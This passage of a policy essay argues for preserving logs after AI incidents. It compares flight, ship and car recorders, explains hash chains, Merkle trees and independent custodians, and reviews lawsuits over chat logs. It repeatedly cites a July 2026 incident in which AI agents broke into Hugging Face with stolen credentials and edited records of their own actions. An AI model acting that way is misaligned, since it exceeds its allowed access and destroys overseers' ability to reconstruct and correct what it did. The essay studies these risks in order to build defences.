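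The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information among its members is the nearest equivalent in AI. It would complement an incident record but could not replace one. Aviation uses both routine flight data monitoring and crash recorders because each does something the other cannot. After a fatal commuter crash in Alaska, the NTSB's *Bering Air Crash Attributed to Excess Aircraft Weight and Improper Airspeed Management* repeated the agency's calls for wider use of such monitoring and for crash-resistant recorders on certain aircraft.

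### Ships and cars

In shipping, one party can own recorded data while another has custody of it. Large ships on international voyages carry a voyage data recorder, which stores position, speed, radar images and sound from the bridge. Under guidelines from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, the shipowner always owns the recorder and its data. The owner must ensure that the crew saves the data after an accident, because an investigator will rarely arrive soon enough to do it. The owner must also provide the instructions for decoding the data. The investigator controls the recovery and read-out and has custody of the original data during the investigation, and the owner gets a copy.

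The copy matters because the owner may need the data to make its other ships safe. AI companies would have the same need, and a rule like the maritime one would meet it without letting them keep the original.

A recorder that depends on the ship's systems can still miss data at crucial moments. The container ship Dali lost power shortly before it struck Baltimore's Key Bridge in March 2024. Its recorder kept recording sound from the ship's bridge on backup power, but recorded no sensor data for about a minute.

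Private owners have more control over crash data from cars. Most new American cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar measurements around a crash. A federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 563, sets the minimum data these recorders must save, but doesn't require carmakers to install them. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need that person's consent or a court's permission to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigators, emergency medical services and some researchers.

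Data is of little use to an owner who cannot read it, so Part 563 requires each manufacturer to ensure that a tool for retrieving it is on sale. Crash investigators still depend on the manufacturer to license or supply the tool. The regulation does not cover the video and driver-assistance logs that some cars send to their makers' servers, the kind of data at issue in disputes over Tesla crashes.

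| Record | How much it keeps | Owner | Who controls it after an accident | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airliner's voice recorder | Two hours, moving to 25 | Aircraft's owner or operator | Investigator, who later returns it | Common technical standard |
| Ship's voyage data recorder | 12 hours on older models, 30 days on newer ones | Shipowner | Investigator, with a copy for the owner | International performance standard |
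| US car's event data recorder | Five seconds before the crash, moving to 20 | Car's owner or lessee | Owner, with exceptions for courts and safety agencies | Minimum list; retrieval tool on sale |
| AI developer's logs | Mostly the developer's choice | Depends on contracts | Developer, unless a law or court intervenes | Developer's own |

### What carries over to AI

AI regulators can apply the principle behind the move to 25 hours, that a recorder has to keep evidence for longer than people take to realise they need it. In aviation people usually realise this within hours, but in the July 2026 breach it took ten weeks, so a comparable rule for AI would have to require evidence to be kept for months.

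Responders to an AI incident can also forget to preserve evidence, as happened with Alaska's circuit breaker. OpenAI's responders wiped compromised machines while the agents were still a threat, and people in that position cannot be relied on to think about evidence. Companies could set alerts to trigger copying of the evidence automatically, or assign the copying to someone outside the response team.

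The recorder itself is much harder to copy for AI. A flight recorder is a separate device that meets a published standard and stores a fixed list of measurements. The Alaska aircraft's recorders came from specialist manufacturers, so neither Boeing nor the airline designed the record that investigators would use to judge them. A laboratory can buy the equipment and practise before an accident. An AI developer writes its own logging software, decides what to log, and can change both with the next update, so an investigator might first see the log format on the day of the incident.

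Regulators could narrow this gap by copying the rule for cars: requiring a minimum list of fields and obliging developers to supply a tool for reading them. The fields could include the exact model version, the time of each tool call, its arguments and result, and the account under which it ran. These records would have shown which of the July agents connected to Hugging Face and when. They would have shown much less about why, because that evidence was in free text, some of it in terms the agents had made up, and no fixed list of measurements can capture language as well as 88 parameters capture an aircraft's flight.

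Separating a recorder from those it records also makes the record harder to alter. A pilot can stop a voice recorder by pulling its circuit breaker but cannot rewrite the earlier recording from the cockpit, whereas the July agents had enough access to edit their own message board. Logs that an agent can alter are weaker evidence than a sealed recorder, even if they are complete. Designers of recorders for robots have tried to restore some of that separation.

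Privacy changes the problem more than any technical difference does. A voice recorder captures a few employees who know it is there, whereas an AI developer's logs may mix the incident with unrelated conversations from thousands of customers. An investigator therefore cannot simply take all the logs, but letting the developer search them brings back the risk of selective disclosure. OpenAI's first batches of transcripts left out most of the agents' activity because of such selection. One compromise is for the investigator to write the search, run it on the developer's premises and test the results against a random sample. The analogy with aviation is closest for a developer's internal tests, where there are few customers to protect and the case for taking a full copy is strong.

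The voice recorder's publication rules are a better model than the data recorder's. An investigator of AI incidents could keep raw conversations private but be required to publish the relevant parts of transcripts, and the investigator, rather than the developer, would decide what is relevant. The spectrogram episode is a reason for caution about publishing technical exhibits too. AI systems often store text as lists of numbers, and researchers have sometimes been able to recover much of the original text from them.

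Logs have one practical advantage over a flight recorder, because an investigator can take an exact copy and leave the developer with a working original. However, a developer that keeps its logs has less reason to accept limits on what it says in public.

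## An independent custodian holds a copy or proof from the start

An investigator who takes over a developer's logs after an incident gets only the records that remain. In the July 2026 case, a less careful company than OpenAI could have lost, selected or altered records in the ten weeks before the discovery. Supporters of an independent custodian conclude that it must hold a full copy of the records, or at least a proof of what they contained, before anything goes wrong, so that whatever the developer later produces can be compared with it.

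### From robots to AI agents

The idea of building a recorder into an autonomous machine comes from robotics. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield later began writing software for the recorder, and Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) extends the argument to AIs in general.

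*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. The record has fields for sensor readings, motor commands, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. When the memory is full, the newest record replaces the oldest, as in an aircraft flight recorder.

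The draft would not help much against a dishonest operator. Nearly all the operational fields are optional, so a robot could comply while recording little more than the time. Each record ends with a checksum, a code that reveals accidental damage, but anyone who edits the record can compute a new one. The recorder can also be software inside the robot's controller, which leaves the operator in charge of it.

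The same research project has tried the recorder in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore an exoskeleton, a mechanical frame fitted to the body. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewed the wearer and witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside the recorder's data. Investigators of an AI incident would also need both kinds of evidence, since logs rarely show what staff were thinking.

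Proposals for AI systems add cryptography and, in some cases, an outside custodian. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging a model's whole lifecycle, from its training data to its incidents. The log would also record human decisions, including who approved a release or waived a safety control, and why. The company could keep the log and use an outside timestamping service to protect it, or several companies could write to one ledger run by a neutral party.

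*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that stores, for each action an agent takes, what the model proposed, what any automatic safety rule decided, whether a person approved, which command ran and what it changed. It also stores the sources the agent had consulted, the software versions and the chain of delegation. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. That is a serious omission for incident work, because the outside reviewers based their conclusion about why the July agents attacked Hugging Face largely on the agents' reasoning.

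Standards require less than these proposals. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's logging rule for high-risk systems does not require cryptographic protection. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) shows that the company still decides, among other things, whether to log full content, where to store it and who may read or export it. A draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, defines an audit format for agents that links entries by hashes and makes signatures optional. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the draft has no mechanism for depositing those hashes on a public blockchain or for disclosing selected entries. A company could follow both the EU rule and the IETF draft and still be the only holder of its logs.

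### What the custodian could hold

The simplest arrangement is to give the custodian a full copy of the records. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, called this a digital safety-deposit box: a client sends a document to a service, which records the time and keeps a copy for later comparison. They saw four problems with it. The service can read the document, long documents take a lot of time to send and space to store, and the service may damage or lose its copy. The service may also collude with the client to certify a false date.

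A full copy is very useful to an investigator because it survives even if the developer deletes its own. But it has to be large, since the logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping include even those of any second model that checks the first one's answers. Keeping a full copy also means that everything sensitive in the developer's logs is stored in two places.

Encryption can reduce that exposure. The developer sends an encrypted copy and divides the key among, say, a regulator, a university laboratory and itself, so that any two can open the copy and nobody can do so alone. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 42. The developer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 42 and rises by 5 at each step, then gives the holders the points at steps 1, 2 and 3, whose heights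 are 47, 52 and 57. The holders of 47 and 57 can see that the line rises by 10 over two steps, and trace it back to 42. The holder of 52 alone could draw a line through that point to any key at all. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, which stops a single share from leaking hints.)

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a related arrangement for dealings between AI agents. If the parties opt in, a recorder keeps an encrypted recording that can be opened only on terms they agreed to beforehand. A separate hash shows that a recording produced later belongs to the event in dispute. The proposal follows the rules for cockpit voice recorders, which also keep the recording apart from the people who want access to it.

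*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) considers splitting a key among institutions to protect a different secret, the identity of the person behind an AI agent in China. It concedes that requiring several key-holders to cooperate is the best protection against abuse. But the institutions then have to manage, replace and recover keys together, and a legitimate request fails if too few of them respond. Splitting the key also doesn't make the holders independent if the state appoints them all.

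Another weakness of an encrypted copy is that the custodian cannot tell whether it contains logs or nonsense. To check, key-holders could open a few randomly chosen files each month, preferably from internal tests.

The least intrusive option is to deposit a hash, a short code computed from a file. With a good hash function, changing even one letter of the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code. To solve the problems of privacy and storage, Haber and Stornetta proposed sending the service only the hash. The service signs it with the date and returns it, and doesn't need to keep anything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies this method to AI agents, keeping sensitive records inside the company and placing only their hashes outside.

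| | Full copy | Encrypted copy, two of three keys | Hash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the custodian can read | Everything | Nothing, unless two key-holders agree | Nothing |
| If the developer deletes its logs | The custodian still has them | Two key-holders can recover them | The content is lost, but the custodian can show that it existed |
| If the developer alters its logs | The copy shows what changed | The copy shows what changed, once opened | The hash shows that something changed |
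| What a thief gets | All the records | Files that need two keys | Short codes |
| Size | As large as the logs | Slightly larger than the logs | 32 bytes per deposit |

A hash is therefore a poor safeguard against a company that would rather destroy a record than disclose it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) accept that cryptography cannot practically prevent a record holder from destroying digital records. An encrypted copy seems worth the trouble for a developer's internal tests, which raise few privacy problems, but a hash is easier to justify for ordinary customer traffic.

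### How a hash chain exposes a change

Real systems often use a hash function called SHA-256, which turns any file into 32 bytes. It is impractical to calculate by hand, so the example here uses a toy rule that combines two numbers. The rule multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. For 17 and 52, that gives 51 + 364 = 415, so the answer is 15. Changing only one of the two numbers always changes the answer, because neither 3 nor 7 shares a factor with 100. Unlike SHA-256, the toy rule is easy to cheat, because many other pairs also give 15.

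Suppose a developer logs eight events during a test, and a hash function gives each record a two-digit code. In a hash chain, each link combines the previous link with the new record's code.

| Record | Event | Code | Chain | Chain after someone alters record 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test starts | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | Agent requests a software package | 52 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | Agent reads a message | 31 | 62 | 62 |
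| 4 | Agent connects to an outside server | 77 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | Monitor raises a high-priority alert | 88 | 91 | 59 |
| 6 | Engineer opens the alert | 65 | 28 | 32 |
| 7 | Engineer lets the test continue | 41 | 71 | 83 |
| 8 | Test ends | 29 | 16 | 52 |

The developer deposits the last link, 16, with the custodian. Weeks later, an employee changes "high-priority" to "low-priority" in record 5, which changes the record's code from 88 to 12. The fifth link becomes 3 × 25 + 7 × 12 = 159, or 59, and every later link changes too. The last link is now 52 instead of 16, so the log no longer matches the deposit.

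The deposit is essential because the employee can recalculate the later links and produce an internally consistent log. Ojewale and colleagues' prototype includes a program that replays the chain and reports any mismatch, but a log rewritten from the altered entry onwards would pass that check. Only a comparison with a hash that someone else had kept would reveal the change.

Haber and Stornetta used links of this kind to restrain the timestamping service itself. Each certificate includes details from the previous client's request, so the service cannot insert a backdated document without conflicting with certificates that other clients already hold. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and prints its current hash in the New York Times. Anyone rewriting Surety's records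 would therefore also have to replace the printed hash in every library that kept the newspaper.

Long chains are awkward to check. To verify record 5 against the final link, number 16, an investigator needs the fourth link and the codes of all the later records. Crosby and Wallach estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event belonged to a log of 80 million events, while their own method needed three kilobytes.

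### How a Merkle tree shortens the proof

That method uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) had already used trees so that timestamps needed less storage and less work to check. The toy rule gives the following tree for the eight records.

1. Combine neighbouring codes. Records 1 and 2 give 15, records 3 and 4 give 32, records 5 and 6 give 19, and records 7 and 8 give 26.
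2. Combine those results. 15 and 32 give 45 + 224 = 269, or 69, and 19 and 26 give 57 + 182 = 239, or 39.
3. Combine 69 and 39, which gives 207 + 273 = 480, or 80. This is the root.

```
                       80
               /               \
             69                 39
           /    \             /    \
         15      32         19      26
        /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
Code   17  52  31  77     88  65  41  29
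Record  1   2   3   4      5   6   7   8
```

The custodian keeps only the root, 80. An investigator who wants to check record 5 asks the developer for the record and three numbers from the tree, 65, 26 and 69. The investigator computes the record's code, 88, and combines it with 65 to get 19. Then 19 and 26 give 39, and 69 and 39 give 80, which matches the root. With the altered record, whose code was 12, the same steps give 91, 55 and 92, which does not match.

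In a log of eight records, the proof for any one record takes three hashes, because halving eight three times leaves one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20. With 32-byte hashes, that proof is 640 bytes, and the custodian checks it against a single 32-byte root. Sending the hashes of all the records instead would take about 34 megabytes.

The custodian can also use a tree to check that the developer has only added records to a log. Suppose the custodian received the root 69 after record 4 and the root 80 after record 8. The developer sends 39, and the custodian combines 69 with it to get 80, so the longer log must begin with the same four records. The general version of this proof, in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162*, needs at most 21 hashes for a log of about a million records.

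*RFC 9162* describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the digital certificates that let browsers check they have reached the right website. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates, so the technique works at large scale. That paper applies the technique to the actions of AI agents on a computer. *NovaFabric* (2026) does something similar for complete agent sessions and adds a trusted timestamp to each.

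### What the proof misses

A matching root proves that a record has not changed since the deposit. In a test of 10,000 invented events, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered records at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught nine out of ten edits and deletions, missing only those at the end, where no later record depended on the altered one. Adding Merkle trees caught them all. When the researchers created a second, internally consistent version of the log, only roots deposited outside exposed it. They designed both the attacks and the checks, so the results are better evidence that the mathematics works as expected than of how the system would cope with a real intruder.

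The mathematics cannot show whether a record was true. If the monitor had originally labelled the alert "low-priority", the tree would have preserved the false label. An event that nobody logged is not in the tree. A developer could also keep two logs, each with a valid root, and show the regulator the one with the alert and everyone else the one without it. *RFC 9162* acknowledges that a dishonest log operator can get around its checks by showing different versions to different users.

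Numbering the records is an easy way to detect some missing ones. If record 6 follows record 4, someone has removed record 5. Depositing the number of records along with the root also helps, because an investigator then knows how many to expect. With a deposited count, OpenAI's outside reviewers would have known on the first day how many transcripts they were missing, though they still could not have used it to detect an action that bypassed the logging software and never got a number.

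The logging system could write and sign a "still running" entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that a gap shows that someone has switched off the logs or the system has failed. Deposits also need a schedule, so that a missing one is noticeable. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' example of an agent that performs one action per second, a deposit every 100 records leaves at most 100 seconds of history open to rewriting, and one every 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes. A company that delays its deposits lengthens that period, so someone has to check that they arrive on time.

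Entries are harder to falsify or omit when the recorder is outside the system. This matters especially for AI agents, because the July agents tried to alter records of their own actions. Under *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an organisation that lets in another organisation's agent keeps its own signed log of the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool it called and a hash of its request, so both organisations have records of the same event. The scheme works for agents that identify themselves with a valid certificate, but an agent using stolen credentials, as in July, might appear in the log under its victim's name.

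Hardware can also help verify the software that writes the log. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an agent's own signed log to a logbook kept by the crew, which may be honest but depends on their word. Sokolov proposes that a security chip measure which software and model the computer has loaded, and sign that measurement together with a hash of the agent's result. In a small trial, the check detected a simulated change of model, a replayed old measurement, and a forged result. The trial used software that imitated a security chip, so it demonstrates the procedure but not the security of a real chip. The approach also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

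A developer can still maintain two logs, which only comparison can reveal. The simplest way to compare is for custodians to exchange the roots they have received. Crosby and Wallach insist on this kind of checking, because a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident in any useful sense. A more organised method uses witnesses, which are computers that sign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, describes 15 such devices held by trusted custodians around the world.

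If a valid root needs signatures from 8 of 15 witnesses, two conflicting versions can both qualify only if at least one witness signs both, because 8 + 8 is more than 15. Requiring 10 signatures raises that overlap to at least five. Witnesses do not read the records, though, so they would also sign a log whose entries are consistent but false.

Some designs try to prevent a second log or make it easy to detect. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) ties each running copy of an AI service to a single log, identified by a cryptographic key. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), which covers messaging services' directories of encryption keys, notes that hiding entries from some users permanently splits the log into two versions. All their later roots differ, so a single comparison at any time afterwards would expose the split.

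### Cost, theft and privacy

Developers would have a weak case for objecting to the expense if the custodian received only hashes, not a second copy of every record. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder added about 48 millionths of a second per event in their main test, and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. They projected that depositing roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network linked to the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They acknowledge that a blockchain is mainly useful when the parties have not agreed on a neutral body beforehand. A law that named the custodian would provide that body, which could then receive the roots without a blockchain.

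Full copies cost more, by an amount that depends on what they cover. The roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI's reviewers ended up with would take up 26 gigabytes, assuming an average of five million tokens each and four bytes per token, and would fit on a phone. Cost is a serious objection to copying every conversation that hundreds of millions of people have with a chatbot.

The risk of theft also depends on the design. A custodian with full copies from several developers would be a very attractive target, because one break-in could expose all of them. If the copies were encrypted, a thief would also need two keys from separate institutions. Hashes are safer still, but a thief can sometimes guess what was hashed. If a record can only contain "approved" or "refused", the thief can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents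 this.

Privacy is the hardest of these objections to answer. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed organisations that use algorithmic systems and found that their automatic records commonly included customer information. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes. Requiring an outside copy of all conversations would also break the promise of zero data retention that some business customers have received.

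Separate keys for each record would limit what an investigator can read. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys that open only those records. But this limit depends on the developer's cooperation. All the keys for a batch derive from one master key, so a court order requiring the developer to hand over the master key would make the whole batch readable.

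The same design offers a way to delete personal data from copies already held by outside parties. Destroying the batch's master key makes the encrypted records unreadable in every copy, while the hashes and roots remain valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this would count as erasure under European privacy law. Crosby and Wallach instead describe a tree that lets a log's operator delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A custodian of AI logs could use this tree to enforce a retention period instead of keeping everything indefinitely.

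### When the developer pays the custodian

A custodian that depends on a developer's fees has reasons to favor the developer. It might ignore a late deposit, accept a "corrected" file, or warn the developer before an investigator asks for something. Hardly anyone has served as a custodian of AI logs yet, so there is little direct evidence of how one would behave. Haber and Stornetta considered the same problem with timestamping services, whose clients also pay them, and concluded that a signature from the service was not enough.

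One of their answers prevents the client from choosing the witnesses. The document's hash determines which members of a large group must sign it, so a cheat cannot pick friends. Suppose half the members would sign a false date and 20 signatures are required. The cheat would have to try about a million versions of the document (2 to the 20th power) before the hash selected only dishonest members. A computer could do that quickly, so a real scheme would need more signatures. With 60, the cheat would need about a billion billion attempts.

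That protects dates and hashes, but someone still has to hold a full copy and can lose it. Legislators could reduce the conflict by having a regulator choose the custodian and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that no developer can dismiss it. The custodian should report missed deposits to the regulator automatically. If a different body kept the roots, the custodian also could not quietly replace a file, because the new file would not match them.

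Finding a suitable custodian may be harder than writing the rules. The large cloud companies have the storage and the security staff, but several of them develop AI models or have invested in companies that do. Independence is also limited in the witness network, where one team, TrustFabric, operates the 15 devices. transparency.dev says the network would be stronger with more independent operators.

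A government custodian would not need the developer's money, but it might want to read the logs for other purposes, such as tracking a dissident who uses the chatbot. In its own field, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* advises against entrusting secrets to an authority that courts cannot restrain. In a country with such a government, a developer could still deposit hashes with foreign witnesses, who could not read the logs or be forced to reveal them.

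## Courts, users and families obtain the records

People harmed by an AI system can already ask a court to order its developer to hand over evidence, without waiting for a public investigator or an independent custodian. Supporters of this route argue that the people harmed have the strongest reason to examine the logs and should be able to compel their release. A related argument is that people whose words are in the logs should have a say over who reads them. These claims can conflict when the logs one person needs as evidence contain someone else's private conversations.

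### How a lawsuit reaches the logs

In the United States, once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence and suspend routine deletion, which lawyers call a litigation hold. OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence about the July 2026 breach probably began by 20 July, when it learned that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The duty would not have covered anything OpenAI's systems had routinely deleted in May or June.

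After a claimant sues, each side can use discovery to demand documents and data from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Federal Rule 26 limits discovery to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Either side can also subpoena outsiders, such as a cloud host.

The small manufacturer in the kettle example would have to sue an unnamed defendant, get the court's permission to subpoena the host, learn the retailer's name, and then find out from the retailer whose model ran the assistant. If that takes two months, the developer may have deleted its abuse-monitoring logs before it hears of the case. OpenAI, for example, normally keeps these logs for up to 30 days.

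Federal Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies if a company had a duty to keep the data, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the data is not available anywhere else. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order a remedy no greater than the harm, such as letting the claimant tell the jury what is missing. The judge may impose a more severe penalty, either telling the jury it may assume the data was unfavourable or ending the case, only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

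It would be hard to punish OpenAI under this rule for wiping its compromised machines. OpenAI acted in an emergency and saved other evidence, so intent would be hard to prove. A claimant who needed evidence that existed only on those machines would still have lost it. State courts have their own rules on lost evidence, and several of the best-known cases against OpenAI are in California state court.

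### When lawyers hire the investigators

After a serious breach, a company often has its lawyers hire outside forensic experts. US law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice and, separately, material prepared because a lawsuit is likely. Either protection can cover an expert's work for the lawyers, so the company may be able to withhold the expert's report. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July breach, OpenAI retained the security firm CrowdStrike to assist counsel.

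This is normal practice and doesn't suggest that OpenAI was hiding anything. It also doesn't make the logs privileged, because the protection covers communications and analysis but not the underlying facts. A claimant could still demand the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI might withhold CrowdStrike's explanation of them, and that explanation could save an outsider months of work.

Courts do not always let a company withhold an investigation report because lawyers directed the work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on its data breach by the security firm Mandiant. Lawyers had directed the investigation, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant and would have needed a similar report for business reasons. The retailer Target had more success in 2015 after running two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and the other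 for its lawyers.

Privilege can also affect what investigators write down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in interviews that lawyers sometimes tell forensic firms not to produce a written report, in case a court orders its release. The company's own engineers then have less to learn from. The NTSB avoids much of this problem by requiring parties to give it the findings of their internal reviews. A court hearing a private lawsuit generally cannot require this if the findings are privileged.

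### Europe's presumption of defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes withholding evidence riskier for defendants. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It may also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

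If the defendant does not disclose the evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the user. The user has only a screenshot, and the developer refuses to disclose the model version and the full context. The developer would then have to prove that the product was not defective, and the best evidence for that is probably in the logs it withheld. The claimant still has to show the injury and its cause. However, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely.

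The directive's disclosure rule covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that had deleted its logs on an ordinary schedule might avoid the presumption. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping certain logs would help, but it applies only to high-risk systems and has not taken effect.

Many victims also fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. Hugging Face and the kettle manufacturer are companies, so neither could claim under it. The model behind most of the July attack was also still in testing, so OpenAI had probably not placed it on the market.

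The presumption costs less than moving custody, and nobody has to copy customers' conversations in advance. But it only settles who pays. A developer with a damaging record might rather lose a case than disclose it, and the public would then never learn the cause. An independent copy would be available to investigators whatever the developer decided.

### The New York Times and other people's chats

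The largest dispute over chat logs so far came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and wanted chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced the articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted, but did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or businesses with zero data retention.

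The news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to hundreds of millions of people who were not involved in the case. Wang refused to let a ChatGPT user join the lawsuit to oppose the order, so users had to rely on OpenAI, the defendant, to argue for their privacy.

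That order is no longer in force. The parties agreed to end the general duty from 26 September 2025, but the logs OpenAI had already set aside stayed available for the case.

The second dispute concerned how many chats the news organisations could read. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the news organisations' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the entire sample, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order in January 2026. The lawyers and experts who receive the chats must keep them confidential.

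The judges' choice of a random sample was sound for gathering evidence, because a company's own search can miss most of what matters, as OpenAI's first searches did after the July breach. A random sample can also show how often something did not happen, which a search for matching chats cannot.

Disclosing chats reduces users' privacy even when names are removed. In 2006 AOL, an internet company, published about 20 million searches with usernames replaced by numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. Chats can reveal more than searches because people explain their problems at length. A court order that limits access to a few lawyers is much safer than publication, but it still lets strangers read conversations that users never agreed to share with them.

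### A dead relative's conversations

Adam Raine's parents already had many of their son's chats when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. Adam had killed himself that April, at 16, and his parents found long conversations about suicide with ChatGPT on his phone, which they quoted in their complaint. OpenAI denied responsibility, argued that the quotations lacked context, and filed fuller transcripts under seal.

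The family of Suzanne Adams had far fewer records. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted videos of some of his conversations with ChatGPT, in which it appeared to support his delusions. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December and alleged that OpenAI had refused to provide the complete chats. The two cases suggest that the records a family has at the start may depend on whether it can unlock a phone.

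The two cases also raise different questions about consent. Adam's parents wanted their own child's words, while Adams's estate wanted the words of the man who killed her, and she had no account that contained them. In most US states, the law lets an executor read a dead person's electronic communications only if that person had agreed, and it is unclear how far this applies to chatbot conversations. EU data protection law lets living people request a copy of their data or ask a company to erase it, but leaves the data of the dead to national law.

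A sensible rule would require the dead user's consent when a relative wants to inherit the chats as a keepsake, but not when a claimant makes a plausible case that the chats contributed to a death. That claimant needs the relevant chats as evidence, and a judge can restrict who else reads them. The company should preserve the chats when it learns of the death, because a grieving family may not consult a lawyer for months.

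Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported in November that OpenAI still faced several legal claims that ChatGPT had contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes. Officials can also obtain chats. The Florida Attorney General said that state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

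### The case for keeping little or nothing

Keeping no record protects privacy best, because nobody can steal, leak or subpoena a conversation that no longer exists. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and they may stop asking if they expect strangers to read the answers later. Logs that help a bereaved family could also show a government who asked about an abortion or a protest. A court can limit what one claimant does with the logs, but it cannot guarantee that a later government or a thief will respect those limits.

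This is the reasoning behind zero data retention, which a hospital might choose so that patients' details do not accumulate at an AI company. The exceptions to such arrangements differ between providers.

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) gave US companies a reason to think harder about that choice when it announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to Robinson (2026), prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and were warned about, and of what the system did.

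Under the memo, prosecutors should test whether choices such as zero data retention are reasonable given the risks of the work. Its sample questions include whether independent staff can piece together an agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Robinson's example is an agent that changes the price in a supply contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight.

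The memo gives companies an incentive to keep logs, but it does not require them to do so or ban zero data retention. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations". Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges. A company can get credit for detecting a problem in time to fix and report it, which is difficult without records. Claimants in private lawsuits gain nothing directly, but they can ask for any logs that companies keep because of the memo.

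Zero data retention restricts the AI provider but not its customer, which makes it easier to protect privacy and still reconstruct an incident. The hospital can keep its own encrypted log of what its agent did, storing patients' words briefly and tool calls and approvals for longer. If the hospital also keeps nothing, prosecutors are likely to ask why. It is still unknown how they will treat a company that deleted data to comply with privacy law.

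The case for keeping no records is strong for a person's conversation about an illness, but weak for a developer's internal tests or for an agent that can move money or run commands on other people's computers.

### Why access alone often fails claimants

Even when the records exist, a claimant may have to know what they contain to get them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) calls this a Catch-22, because a court asks why the claimant needs to see inside the system, and the information that would best explain why is in there. Companies also resist requests on grounds such as trade secrecy, users' privacy and expense.

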